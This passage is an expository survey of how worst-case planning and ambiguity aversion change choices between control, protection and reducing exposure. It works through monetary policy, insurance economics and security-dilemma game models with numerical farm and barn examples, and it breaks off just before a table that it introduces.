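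They also show that preparing for one kind of worst case can leave a central bank exposed to another. Using a slightly delayed version of the Taylor rule, they calculate that the best response coefficients are 3.10 and 1.41 when shocks can take any form and almost any size. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the bank has misjudged how strongly interest rates affect output, and a forceful rule magnifies any such mistake. Under this rule, the economy can become unstable even if the model's coefficients differ only slightly from their estimates, within a 20 per cent confidence region. With response coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, the economy stays stable throughout a 60 per cent region.

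### Barlevy's argument

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, concludes that robust control doesn't generally lead to more forceful policy. He attributes the forceful responses to asymmetries in the models that economists happened to study first, and in his view an expected-utility policymaker would often respond to those asymmetries in the same way. He adds that results about robustness may not hold in a different model.

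One of his examples concerns disturbances that fade over time. Each period's disturbance is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus a fresh shock, and the policymaker has to act before seeing it. A policymaker who knows $\rho$ offsets that fraction of the previous disturbance. If $\rho$ is known only to be between 0.5 and 0.9, the worst-case policymaker offsets about 0.77, more than the midpoint of 0.7, because underestimating a persistent disturbance causes misses for longer than overestimating a brief one does.

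An expected-utility policymaker's response shifts in the same direction. One who thinks all values of $\rho$ between 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely offsets about 0.74, and one who thinks $\rho$ is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances, offsets about 0.82. The worst-case policymaker can therefore intervene either more strongly or less strongly than an expected-utility policymaker with the same range, depending on the probabilities the expected-utility policymaker assigns within it.

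Another example, a simplified version of Giannoni's model, raises a doubt about what "forceful" means. A central bank wants both output $y$ and inflation $\pi$ to stay at zero, but a shock $x$ ties them together through

$$\pi=\lambda y+x.$$

If the bank minimizes $y^2+\pi^2$ and knows that $\lambda$ is 1, it lets inflation rise by half the shock and output fall by the same amount. If $\lambda$ could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the bank plans for 0.5, where lowering inflation by a given amount requires the largest fall in output. It then lets inflation rise by 0.8 of the shock and expects output to fall by 0.4 of it.

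Barlevy describes this as stabilizing output more aggressively and inflation less aggressively. The arithmetic is the same as for the farmer's pump, with output in place of pumping and inflation in place of the water level. When the farmer goes from 0.5 to 0.4, she seems to be intervening less. So whether robustness strengthens or weakens intervention can depend on which variable we treat as the instrument and which as the target.

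### Using an instrument and acquiring one

In all of these models, the agent's instruments are fixed. A central bank that moves its interest rate more forcefully doesn't gain new powers or take options away from anyone else. A gentle policy also doesn't show that the bank is content with the powers it has.

The farmer whose pump has an uncertain strength shows how different the two questions can be. Suppose she can buy a second pump with a known strength of 1 and run it alongside the old one. She would pay at most the amount by which it lowers her cost, shown here as a multiple of $x^2$.

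| What she knows about the old pump | Expected-utility farmer's price | Worst-case farmer's price |
|---|---|---|
| Its strength is 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Between −0.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

As her doubts grow, the worst-case farmer uses her old pump less and would pay more for a new one. In the last row, she has stopped pumping, yet she would pay twice as much for the new pump as the expected-utility farmer, who still uses the old one. An observer who judged her demand for control by how much she pumps would wrongly conclude that it was falling. She would pay less if the new pump were also unreliable, as other forms of control may be.

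The pond with unpredictable inflows lets us compare control with reducing exposure. Suppose the penalty parameter is 4, and compare the farmer with another farmer who trusts her main model and expects no inflow. Both have a working pump and could buy an identical second pump, which would halve the cost of any given amount of pumping. They could instead build an earth bank that halves the effect of every inflow or, if all the inflows come through the neighbour's sluice gate, weld it shut.

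| Remedy | Farmer who trusts her model | Worst-case farmer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pump | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bank of earth | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Welded gate | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Planning for the worst raises the value of the second pump, a form of control, about as much as it raises the value of the earth bank, which reduces exposure. The welded gate is worth a little more than the bank because it stops the inflows completely, while the bank only halves their effect. A taller bank that stopped them completely would also be worth 0.14, and the farmer would choose the cheaper of the two.

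The monetary studies can't test that last choice because they include no one like the neighbour with the gate. In Giannoni's model, households and firms adjust their spending and prices to the central bank's rule but can't resist the bank or acquire powers of their own. The farmer's prices are likewise based on the assumption that the neighbour does nothing about the gate.

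## Insurance models: lowering the chance of a loss or its size

At the pond, the farmer's remedies either stopped an inflow or weakened its effect. Many precautions only make a loss less likely. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) names two things people can do about a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the chance of the loss, while self-insurance lowers its size. *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich) gives the examples of locks, which make a burglary less likely, and sprinklers, which make a fire less costly. Good brakes do both, because they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

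Self-protection resembles a modest form of control because it changes how likely the event is, while self-insurance resembles reducing exposure because it makes the event matter less. The match is loose, and insurance economics doesn't depend on it. A lock doesn't let the homeowner decide whether a burglar comes, and someone who moves off a flood plain lowers the chance of being flooded without gaining any influence over the river. The terms also cover very different acts. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies them to countries pursuing their own security, and a country might lower the chance of an attack by signing a treaty or by disarming its neighbour.

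### A barn that may burn

Suppose the farmer would lose 50 if her barn burned down. She has two models of how fires start. In one, careless visitors start them, and the chance of a fire is 0.2. In the other, lightning starts them, and the chance is 0.3. A watchman would cut the first chance to 0.1 but wouldn't change the second.

If she maximizes expected utility and weights the models equally, the watchman lowers her average chance of a fire from 0.25 to 0.2, which is worth 2.5. If she plans for the worst, she plans for lightning with or without him, so hiring him is worth nothing to her. She could instead halve the loss by storing half her goods elsewhere. That is worth 6.25 to her if she maximizes expected utility and 7.5 if she plans for the worst.

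Now suppose she fears an arsonist instead of lightning. If there is an arsonist, the chance of a fire is 0.4, and a watchman would cut it to 0.1. In her other model the danger is faulty wiring, and the chance of a fire is 0.2 whether or not she hires him. The watchman is now worth 7.5 if she maximizes expected utility and 10 if she plans for the worst. The second figure is 10 rather than 15 because wiring becomes the worst case once she hires the watchman. Storing half the goods elsewhere is also worth 7.5 and 10, so neither kind of agent has a reason to prefer one precaution to the other.

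The table adds two cases in which the watchman helps under both models.

| What protection does | Chance of fire in each model | Value to an expected-utility agent | Value to a worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only in the milder model | 0.2 to 0.1; stays at 0.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Cuts both chances by the same amount | 0.2 to 0.1; 0.3 to 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Halves both chances | 0.2 to 0.1; 0.3 to 0.15 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
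| Works only in the worse model | Stays at 0.2; 0.4 to 0.1 | 7.5 | 10 |

Write $\bar p$ for the average chance of a fire and $p_{\max}$ for the highest, and add a prime for the same figures after protection. The worst-case agent's price for protection exceeds the expected-utility agent's by

$$50\left[(p_{\max}-\bar p)-(p'_{\max}-\bar p')\right].$$

Planning for the worst case makes lowering the chance of a loss more valuable when doing so brings the highest chance closer to the average, and less valuable when it widens the gap. Halving the size of the loss always halves the extra expected loss from using the highest chance instead of the average.

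A very wide model set greatly lowers the value of protection. If the farmer, who plans for the worst case, can't rule out a model in which the barn is sure to burn whether or not she hires a watchman, the watchman is worth nothing to her. Storing half the goods elsewhere is then worth 25.

### A smoother dislike of ambiguity

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found that aversion to ambiguity raises self-insurance but may lower self-protection. Their agent is less extreme than a worst-case agent. It uses a rule that Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, and scores a choice by

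$$\phi^{-1}\left(E[\phi(U)]\right).$$

Here $U$ is the expected utility of the choice under one model, and $E$ averages over the models using the agent's weights. The function $\phi$ flattens as $U$ rises, so a fall in $U$ under one model hurts the agent more than an equal rise under another helps. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the agent maximizes expected utility. Berger (2014) points out in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* that the opposite limit, infinite ambiguity aversion, gives the maxmin rule.

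The example with careless visitors and lightning shows the approach to that limit. Let $\phi(U)=-e^{-U/\tau}$, where a lower $\tau$ means a stronger dislike of ambiguity.

| $\tau$ | Weight on the lightning model before any precaution | Value of the watchman | Value of halving the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.93 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.14 | 7.15 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 7.43 |
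| Close to 0 | Close to 100% | Close to 0 | Close to 7.5 |

Most of the change comes well before the limit of strict worst-case planning, so a less extreme agent can also lose interest in the watchman. The weights shift the way probabilities do under multiplier preferences, except that here the distortion applies to whole models instead of single outcomes.

### Why protection can lose value even when it works

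The watchman loses value in this table because he doesn't help against lightning. Alary and colleagues found that an ambiguity-averse agent pays less for protection even in their basic case, where it lowers the chance of loss by the same amount in every model.

They show that such an agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility with a distorted chance of loss,

$$\hat p=\frac{E[p\,\phi'(U)]}{E[\phi'(U)]},$$

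where $p$ is the chance of loss under each model and $\phi'$ is the slope of the curve. The slope is steepest under the models with the lowest expected utility, so these count for most and $\hat p$ is above the average. If the agent owns $w$ and may lose $L$, its price per unit for a small cut in the chance of loss is

$$\frac{u(w)-u(w-L)}{\hat p\,u'(w-L)+(1-\hat p)\,u'(w)},$$

where $u$ is now the utility of wealth and $u'$ is the value of a little extra money. The top line is the benefit of avoiding a loss, and $\hat p$ doesn't appear in it. The bottom line is the average value of the money spent. A homeowner pays for a lock whether or not a burglar gets in, and misses the money more if one does. An owner who thinks a burglary more likely therefore finds the lock more expensive in terms of utility.

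Suppose she owns 100, may lose 50, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Her models put the chance of loss at 0.1 and 0.3. She would pay about 0.58 to cut both chances by one percentage point as an expected-utility agent, but only about 0.53 as a worst-case agent. Worst-case planning instead raises what she would pay for self-insurance, because extra money after a loss is worth more if a loss is more likely. She would give up 0.33 for one more unit of wealth after a loss as an expected-utility agent, and 0.46 as a worst-case agent.

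The fall in the value of protection is small here and depends on risk aversion. It disappears when payoffs count every unit of money equally, as in the barn example, which is why an equal cut in both chances was worth 5 to both agents. Expected-utility agents can be similarly reluctant to pay for protection. According to Courbage and colleagues, Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt found in 1985 that greater risk aversion always raises self-insurance but can lower self-protection, because protection leaves the agent poorer if the loss happens anyway.

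The same mechanism works in reverse for protection against death. Money is usually worth less to people after they die than before, so a higher chance of death makes spending less painful. Courbage and colleagues report that Nicolas Treich found in 2010 that ambiguity aversion then raises what a person would pay to lower the chance of dying. If money were worth nothing after death, someone who planned for a 0.3 chance of dying instead of 0.2 would pay about 14 per cent more. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey add that Treich's result compares some ambiguity with none, and that making an already ambiguous risk more ambiguous need not raise what a person would pay any further.

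### When self-insurance always rises

The result for self-insurance is firmer but also has conditions. Alary and colleagues assume that the agent is unsure only how likely one outcome is, and that it knows the odds of all the others once that outcome is ruled out. If the only possibilities are a fixed loss and no loss, this assumption always holds, and ambiguity aversion always raises self-insurance. With more outcomes, the result also requires that the insured outcome leave the agent worse off than the others do, taken together.

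The extra demand is for cover against the losses the agent is unsure about, which aren't always the most harmful ones. In one of their examples, a buyer with wealth of 3 may lose 0, 1 or 2. Under one model, losses of 0 and 1 are equally likely and a loss of 2 is impossible. Under the other, a loss of 2 has a probability of one half, and losses of 0 and 1 each have a probability of one quarter. If she is strongly ambiguity-averse, she buys so much cover against a loss of 2 that she ends up with about 1.96 after that loss, but only 1.74 after a loss of 1. This leaves her almost equally well off under either model.

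The farmer's protection also has to be reliable for planning for the worst to make it more valuable to her. Suppose she fits sprinklers that halve the damage when they work, and the chances of fire are the original 0.2 and 0.3. If the sprinklers never fail, they are worth 6.25 to her as an expected-utility agent who uses the midpoint, and 7.5 as a worst-case agent. If their chance of failing could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, they are worth 5 and 4.5 instead. Uncertainty about whether the sprinklers will work reverses the effect of planning for the worst, as it did for attempts at control that might fail.

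Hong and Seog, in *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance Demand When Indemnity is Uncertain*, find a related problem with purchased insurance. If a buyer isn't sure how the insurer will assess a claim, buying more cover exposes her to more uncertainty about the payout. Ambiguity aversion can then raise or lower the amount she buys.

### Snow's opposite result

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion raises both activities. This conflicts with Alary and colleagues' result because Snow assumes that protection lowers the chance of loss by the same proportion in every model, so it takes more percentage points off a high chance than off a low one. In the barn example, this was the row in which the watchman halved both chances. He was worth 6.25 and 7.5, the same as halving the loss, because halving the chance of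 losing 50 reduces the average loss as much as cutting the loss to 25.

Risk aversion complicates the comparison but doesn't change the direction. Suppose the agent spends $e$ on protection and its chance of loss is $\theta p(e)$, where $\theta$ differs between models. Its expected utility under one model is

$$U=u(w-e)-\theta\,p(e)\,D(e),$$

where $D(e)=u(w-e)-u(w-e-L)$ is the harm done by a loss. Two models therefore differ by an amount proportional to $p(e)D(e)$. More protection lowers $p$ but raises $D$, since spending leaves the agent poorer and a poorer agent suffers more from the same loss.

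At the level of spending that is best for an expected-utility agent, the fall in $p$ must outweigh the rise in $D$, because otherwise the last unit spent would use up wealth for no benefit. As Hong and Seog describe Snow's mechanism, spending slightly more would therefore narrow the spread between the models while leaving average utility almost unchanged. An ambiguity-averse agent values the smaller spread, so it spends more.

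If protection instead lowers the chance of loss by the same amount in every model, that chance is $p(e)+\theta$, and the difference between two models is proportional to $D(e)$ alone. Spending raises $D$ and so widens that difference, which leads the ambiguity-averse agent to spend less. The effect is stronger if protection works less well in the worse models. If protection works better in the worse models, but not in full proportion to the chance of loss, the agent may spend more or less.

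Both sets of results can change when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Comparative ambiguity aversion and downside ambiguity aversion* notes that Snow's results need not hold in that case. Alary and colleagues find that with several outcomes, ambiguity aversion can raise spending on protection against an outcome that is only slightly worse than the rest, even if protection reduces the chance of that outcome equally in every model.

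### Paying before the danger arrives

In these models, the agent pays for protection and learns whether it has suffered a loss in the same period. Berger separates the two. His example is a young person deciding whether to exercise, which could make a heart attack in old age less likely or less severe. The effort comes years before the danger, and its cost is the same however likely the heart attack turns out to be. The agent's score becomes

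$$u(w_1-e)+\phi^{-1}\left(E[\phi(U(e))]\right),$$

where $w_1$ is wealth in the first period and $U(e)$ is expected utility in the second. Ambiguity now affects only the benefit of protection.

If the homeowner with logarithmic utility instead pays out of a separate wealth of 100 in the year before a possible loss, she would pay about 0.69 under either rule to cut the chance of loss by one percentage point in both models. Paying in advance doesn't make her poorer when the loss comes, so it doesn't widen the gap between the models. Worst-case planning still raises what she would pay for self-insurance, from 0.40 to 0.60 for an extra unit of wealth after a loss.

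Berger finds that ambiguity aversion increases protection in two situations. If protection lowers the chance of loss more in the worse models, as it does in Snow's, an ambiguity-averse agent spends more on it, provided that its dislike of ambiguity doesn't grow as its prospects improve. If protection lowers the chance of loss equally in every model, the agent spends more only if its dislike of ambiguity weakens as its prospects improve, because better prospects then make the remaining ambiguity easier to bear. A strict maxmin agent doesn't get this benefit, and Berger notes that it protects itself exactly as much as an expected-utility agent.

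Changing the payment date doesn't make protection valuable to a worst-case agent if the protection fails in the worst model. Even if the farmer pays a year ahead, the watchman who couldn't stop lightning is still worth 2.5 to an expected-utility agent and nothing to a worst-case agent. Whether worst-case planning raises or lowers the value of protection therefore depends mainly on how well protection works where the loss is most likely. The timing of the payment matters most in the borderline case, where protection helps equally in every model.

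Berger considers it implausible that protection would work less well in the worse models. This seems reasonable for exercise and heart disease, but less so for protection against people, since in the worst model someone may be determined enough to get round it. If the farmer who fears an arsonist can't rule out that he would bribe the watchman, her highest chance of a fire stays at 0.4 even with the watchman on guard. The watchman, who was worth 10 to her as a worst-case agent, is then worth nothing, though she would still pay 3.75 for him if she were an expected-utility agent who thought a bribe as likely as not.

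## The security dilemma in theory and in game models

An arsonist can get around the farmer's precaution by bribing the watchman. Precautions can also frighten people who meant no harm, which is how the security dilemma between states begins.

### Why states that want only safety may arm

According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997), John Herz identified the security dilemma in 1950 but did not develop it very far. Jervis (1978) worked it out in detail in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each state has to provide for its own safety, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe.

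Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct, because the British often overlooked the threat from their own navy.

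He contrasts this with how people protect themselves and their homes. They can move to a safer neighbourhood, put bars on the windows or avoid dark streets, all of which reduce their exposure and give only criminals reason to worry. The security dilemma arises because states often have no equally harmless way to protect themselves.

Fear can also lead a state to seek control directly. A country that depends on imports may try to take over the places that supply them. Jervis partly explains Japan's drive into China and South-East Asia this way, and adds that the motive would disappear if some authority could guarantee access. Taking control may leave a state with more to protect. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region to guard in order to protect the gateways to India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

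A rival's response explains why a state gains less safety from new weapons than it hoped, but Glaser points out that it doesn't explain why the state should end up less safe than before it bought them. He therefore also considers what the rival infers about the state's motives. If the rival takes the weapons as a sign of greed, it may become more hostile as well as better armed.

### Holding back, attacking and fortifying

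In the game below, two players choose at the same time, and the table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fortify | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If neither player can fortify, both like mutual restraint best, as in the Stag Hunt, a story Jervis takes from Rousseau. The hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

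A worst-case player that can't rule out an attack will attack, because attacking guarantees at least 2 and holding back guarantees only 0. If an expected-utility player thinks the rival will hold back with probability $q$, holding back is worth $4q$ and attacking is worth $3q+2(1-q)=2+q$, so the player holds back if $q$ is above two thirds. Jervis's states also choose by comparing expected values.

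Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both countries built one, the railways would cancel each other out and Britain would lose only money. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which is the 4 in the table. Leaving it out has much the same effect as planning for the worst, because both ignore the benefit of mutual restraint.

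If the players can also fortify, a worst-case player under complete ambiguity will do so, because fortifying guarantees 2.5, more than either alternative. But the option to fortify doesn't always prevent an attack. Suppose the player is sure that the chance of peace is at least 0.6. Holding back then guarantees 2.4, fortifying 2.5 and attacking 2.6, so it attacks. An expected-utility player that used the midpoint of the same range, 0.8, would hold back and expect 3.2. So a moderate amount of ambiguity can make the worst-case player more aggressive than the expected-utility player.

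Jervis thinks the security dilemma is driven more than anything else by how much a state loses if it trusts a rival that attacks. If holding back against an attacker were worth −10 instead of 0, and neither player could fortify, an expected-utility player would need to be more than 92 per cent sure of peace before it held back. It would then behave much like a worst-case player. Jervis compares Austria after the Napoleonic Wars with Britain. Austria had strong neighbours and claimed a right to interfere in their internal affairs, while Britain could wait to see what an aggressor did. An exposed state may therefore try to control its neighbours whether it plans for the worst case or maximises expected utility.

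### The price of attack and of defence

Jervis uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is severe at some times and mild at others. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is whether states can tell weapons and policies that protect a state from those that let it attack.

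The offence-defence balance is close to a relative price. Jervis asks how many dollars a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose the rival spends $100 on such forces, and destroying them would cost the state $80. If forts that would keep them out cost $50, reducing exposure by building the forts is cheaper. If the forts cost $150, removing the rival's options by destroying its forces is cheaper.

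In the game, this cost determines how much a fort is worth. The fort's payoff of 2.5 can be treated as the 4 from peace minus a cost of 1.5. If the cost rose above 2, a worst-case player facing complete ambiguity would attack instead. If it fell below about 1.33, the fort would be worth more than 2.67, and such a player would never attack, whatever the range of chances of peace. This is because attacking beats holding back only when the lowest chance of peace is below two thirds, and it then guarantees less than 2.67.

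The price of restoring safety also affects arms races. Suppose one state spends an extra 100 on its forces, and each side can then restore its safety by spending half as much as the other just spent. The additions are 100, 50, 25 and so on, and their total approaches 200. If each side instead has to spend 1.5 times as much as the other, the additions are 100, 150, 225 and so on, and they grow without limit.

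If the means of attack and defence can be told apart, a state can buy one without the other. Forts with fixed guns, for example, can't invade anyone. Russia chose a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder to supply an invasion into or out of Russia. But when the same army can both attack and defend, a state that wants only protection also gains the power to take away its neighbour's options, and the neighbour can't tell whether the state wanted protection or that power.

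Jervis combines the two variables into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Can't be told apart | Doubly dangerous, with arms races and reasons to strike first | A dilemma remains, but states can often be safe together |
| Can be told apart | States can defend themselves without threatening others, but aggression is possible | Doubly safe |

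Jervis thinks most of history has been closest to the top right. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, and he thinks Europe would have been doubly safe if its leaders had understood the technology. A worst-case agent that was unsure whether attack or defence had the advantage would judge a fort as if attack did, and an attack as if defence did, so its doubt could make both options look worse.

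The theory has critics. Glaser notes that James Fearon found that the frequency of war in broad historical periods runs contrary to the theory's usual predictions. It is also difficult to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

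Unlike the farmer's sorghum, a state's purely protective measures can frighten others if their safety depends on that state being vulnerable. When two countries deter each other with nuclear weapons, each relies on being able to destroy the other's cities in retaliation. A country that could shelter its cities would be free to attack, so Jervis classes city defences as offensive in this setting.

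### Predatory and pre-emptive motives

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, separate two reasons to attack. The predatory motive is what a player gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The pre-emptive motive is what it gains by attacking, instead of holding back, when the rival attacks. Let $P$ be the value of lasting peace, $F$ the payoff from attacking a peaceful rival, $W$ the payoff when both attack and $S$ the payoff from holding back while the rival attacks. A player that expects peace with probability $q$ does better to attack if

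$$q(F-P)+(1-q)(W-S)>0.$$

In the game without forts, the predatory motive is 3 − 4 = −1 and the pre-emptive motive is 2 − 0 = 2.

| What the player assumes | $q$ | Gain from attacking | Peace prevents an attack if it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will certainly hold back | 1 | −1 | At least 3 |
| Either choice is equally likely | 1/2 | 0.5 | At least 5 |
| The worst case, with no limit on the chance of attack | 0 | 2 | No value is enough |

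Chassang and Padro i Miquel's players average over probabilities. If both know exactly what peace is worth, they can coordinate, and only the predatory motive matters. The researchers then give each player its own estimate of that value, with a very small error. A player close to the point where it would switch to attacking can't tell whether the rival's estimate will lead it to attack. If the players are equally armed, peace can then last only if the two motives add up to less than zero, as in the middle row. The game doesn't meet this condition, so even players who average over probabilities and have almost perfect information would end up attacking.

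Only the pre-emptive motive matters to a worst-case player that can't limit the chance of an attack. Greater rewards for peace don't affect its choice. Greater penalties for attacking a peaceful rival don't either, unless they make that outcome worse than mutual attack. The player would hold back if being caught unprepared were no longer worse than mutual attack. For example, if its people could survive a surprise attack well enough to raise $S$ from 0 to 2.1, it would hold back and could still receive the full 4 from peace.

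This makes deterrence less reliable. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that adding weapons can make peace harder to sustain at first, then easier as more are added. Weapons make attacking a peaceful rival less profitable, but they may also make a surprise attack much worse for the victim. The illustrative payoffs below follow this pattern, with peace always worth 4.

| Weapons | $F$ | $W$ | $S$ | Predatory motive | Pre-emptive motive | Sum |
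|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Very destructive | −10 | −50 | −50.5 | −14 | 0.5 | −13.5 |

In the last row, players who average can keep the peace. A strict worst-case player would still attack, because −50 is slightly better than −50.5. This absurd result arises because the set of models includes one in which the rival is certain to attack. The player would hold back if it could be sure that the chance of peace was above about 3.4 per cent.

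The pre-emptive motive can also be negative, as in the game of Chicken, where mutual attack is the worst outcome for both players. Suppose attacking a passive rival is worth 5 and mutual attack is worth −1, while mutual restraint is still worth 4 and being attacked while passive is still worth 0. An expected-utility player attacks if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to hold back. A worst-case player always holds back, because this guarantees at least 0. Planning for the worst therefore prevents an attack in Chicken, although it encourages one in the Stag Hunt.

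### How fear spreads

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows how a few aggressive players can make many others attack. In its game, each player knows its own cost of attacking, $c$, but not its rival's. Costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum. An attacker bears the cost $c$ whatever the rival does, and gains $\mu$ if the rival holds back. A player that holds back loses $d$ if the rival attacks and nothing otherwise.

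Take $\mu=1$, $d=10$ and a maximum cost of 20. Players with costs below 1 attack whatever they expect the other player to do, and they make up 5 per cent of the population. Because of them, players with costs up to 1.45 also do better by attacking. That raises the share of attackers to about 7 per cent, which frightens players with costs up to 1.65 into attacking, and so on. The process stops at a cost of about 1.82, when 9 per cent of players attack.

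These players average over the rival's possible costs. A worst-case player that can't limit the chance of an attack compares $-c$ with $-10$, so it attacks whenever its cost $c$ is below 10.

| Maximum cost | Would attack whatever they expect | Attack if players average | Attack if players plan for the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% | 50% |
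| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 10% |

In the top row, every player would rather attack than hold back against a certain attacker, so nothing stops fear from spreading, and averaging players behave exactly as worst-case players would. In the other rows, some players are peaceful whatever they expect, which limits the spread among averaging players. A worst-case player that expects an attack is afraid even without this spread, because it gives no weight to the peaceful majority.

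Communication can help players who average over their possible opponents. Baliga and Sjöström let each player announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing. If $\mu$ is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which peace is almost certain, even where everyone would have attacked without the announcements. Players with intermediate costs announce "Hawk", while the most peaceful and the most aggressive both announce "Dove". Two peaceful players who hear "Dove" trust each other because aggressive players are rare. A worst-case player that couldn't rule out an aggressive opponent would attack despite hearing "Dove".

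The fear spreads because the more likely one player is to attack, the more the other gains by attacking. In games like Chicken, by contrast, a player who expects an attack has a reason to back down. Baliga and Sjöström point out that uncertainty can help keep the peace in such games by restraining greed.

Their model of weapons inspections includes both effects. A small country may or may not have dangerous weapons, and it doesn't know what kind of power it faces. A greedy power would attack if it thought the country was probably unarmed, while a fearful one would attack if it thought the country was probably armed. By keeping its weapons secret, the country can sometimes leave either kind of power too unsure to attack. This works because both kinds act on probabilities. If they instead planned for the worst case and couldn't rule out either possibility, secrecy would still deter the greedy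 power but would provoke the fearful one.

### Mistrust and misperception

In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish mistrust, which is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, from misperception, which is uncertainty about what it has done. In their basic model, a rival may be a bad type that always attacks. If both players think this is likely enough, both attack, even though two normal players would prefer peace. These players also weigh outcomes by their probability. With the payoffs from the game without forts, they attack when they put the chance of a bad type above one third, because a player needs a two-thirds chance of peace to hold back.

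Misperception can cause conflict even when mistrust is low. Suppose one player moves first, and the other sees an imperfect signal of the move. Attacks always look like attacks, but 10 per cent of peaceful moves do too. The second player thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the first is a bad type, and that a normal first player would hold back. If it sees an apparent attack, the chance that the move was really peaceful is

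$$\frac{0.95\times0.1}{0.95\times0.1+0.05}\approx 0.66.$$

This is just below two thirds, so the second player attacks, although a false alarm is nearly twice as likely as a real attack. If the second player put the chance of a bad type at 4 per cent, it would hold back. A worst-case player that couldn't rule out a bad type would attack after every alarm. It would hold back after a signal of peace, because in this model only a peaceful move can produce that signal.

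So proof of peaceful behaviour can restrain a worst-case player even when reassuring odds can't. Such proof is harder to get when rivals interact repeatedly, because a player may not know that its rival misread an earlier move and may mistake the rival's response for unprovoked aggression. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this "misunderstanding" and find that a single misperception can start a long period of conflict.

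### Pessimism about partners and competitors

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2005), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, come closest to modelling players who plan for the worst. Their players have a probability for what others will do but lack confidence in it. A player scores each action by

$$\lambda M+\gamma m+(1-\lambda-\gamma)E[u],$$

where $M$ is the action's best possible payoff, $m$ is its worst and $E[u]$ is its average under the player's probability. A higher $\lambda$ means more optimism and a higher $\gamma$ means more pessimism. If $\gamma$ is 1, the player considers only the worst payoff. If both are 0, it maximizes expected utility.

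They apply this to two parties in a peace process. Each chooses an effort from 0 to 1. Full peace is worth 1 to each party but requires full effort from both, while partial efforts bring only small benefits. Suppose making full effort lowers a party's payoff by 0.5, and if only one party makes it, each party gets a benefit of 0.1. Without ambiguity, full effort by both parties is an equilibrium, and so is no effort by either.

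Suppose a party expects full effort from the other but has some pessimism and no optimism. Full effort scores $(1-\gamma)+0.1\gamma-0.5$, and no effort scores $0.1(1-\gamma)$. The party makes full effort only if $\gamma$ is below 0.5. Eichberger and colleagues prove that, in cases like this one, enough pessimism makes no effort the only equilibrium, and enough optimism makes full effort the only equilibrium.

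In this game, pessimism prevents peace without leading anyone to attack. The pessimistic party refuses to depend on its partner, which reduces its own exposure but leaves both sides worse off. Players have no way to seize control, so the game can't show whether a pessimist would choose that over refusing to depend on its partner if both were available.

In their models of competing firms, the effect of pessimism again depends on whether actions reinforce or offset each other. When firms choose how much to produce, a pessimistic firm fears that its competitor will flood the market, so it produces less. For example, suppose the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 0.1. Each of two firms produces 0.30 without ambiguity and about 0.27 if $\gamma$ is 0.5. A firm with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 or more produces nothing. When firms choose prices instead, a pessimistic firm fears that its competitor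 will undercut it, so it lowers its own price and competition becomes fiercer.

### How a rival differs from nature

Unlike nature, a rival may strike back if attacked and relax if the agent holds back. The middle and right-hand columns show what difference this makes in the game with forts when the agent knows only the highest chance that the rival will attack. In the middle column, this limit is the same whatever the agent does. In the right-hand column, it applies only if the agent holds back, because the rival always strikes back against an attack. The figures in brackets are the guarantees.

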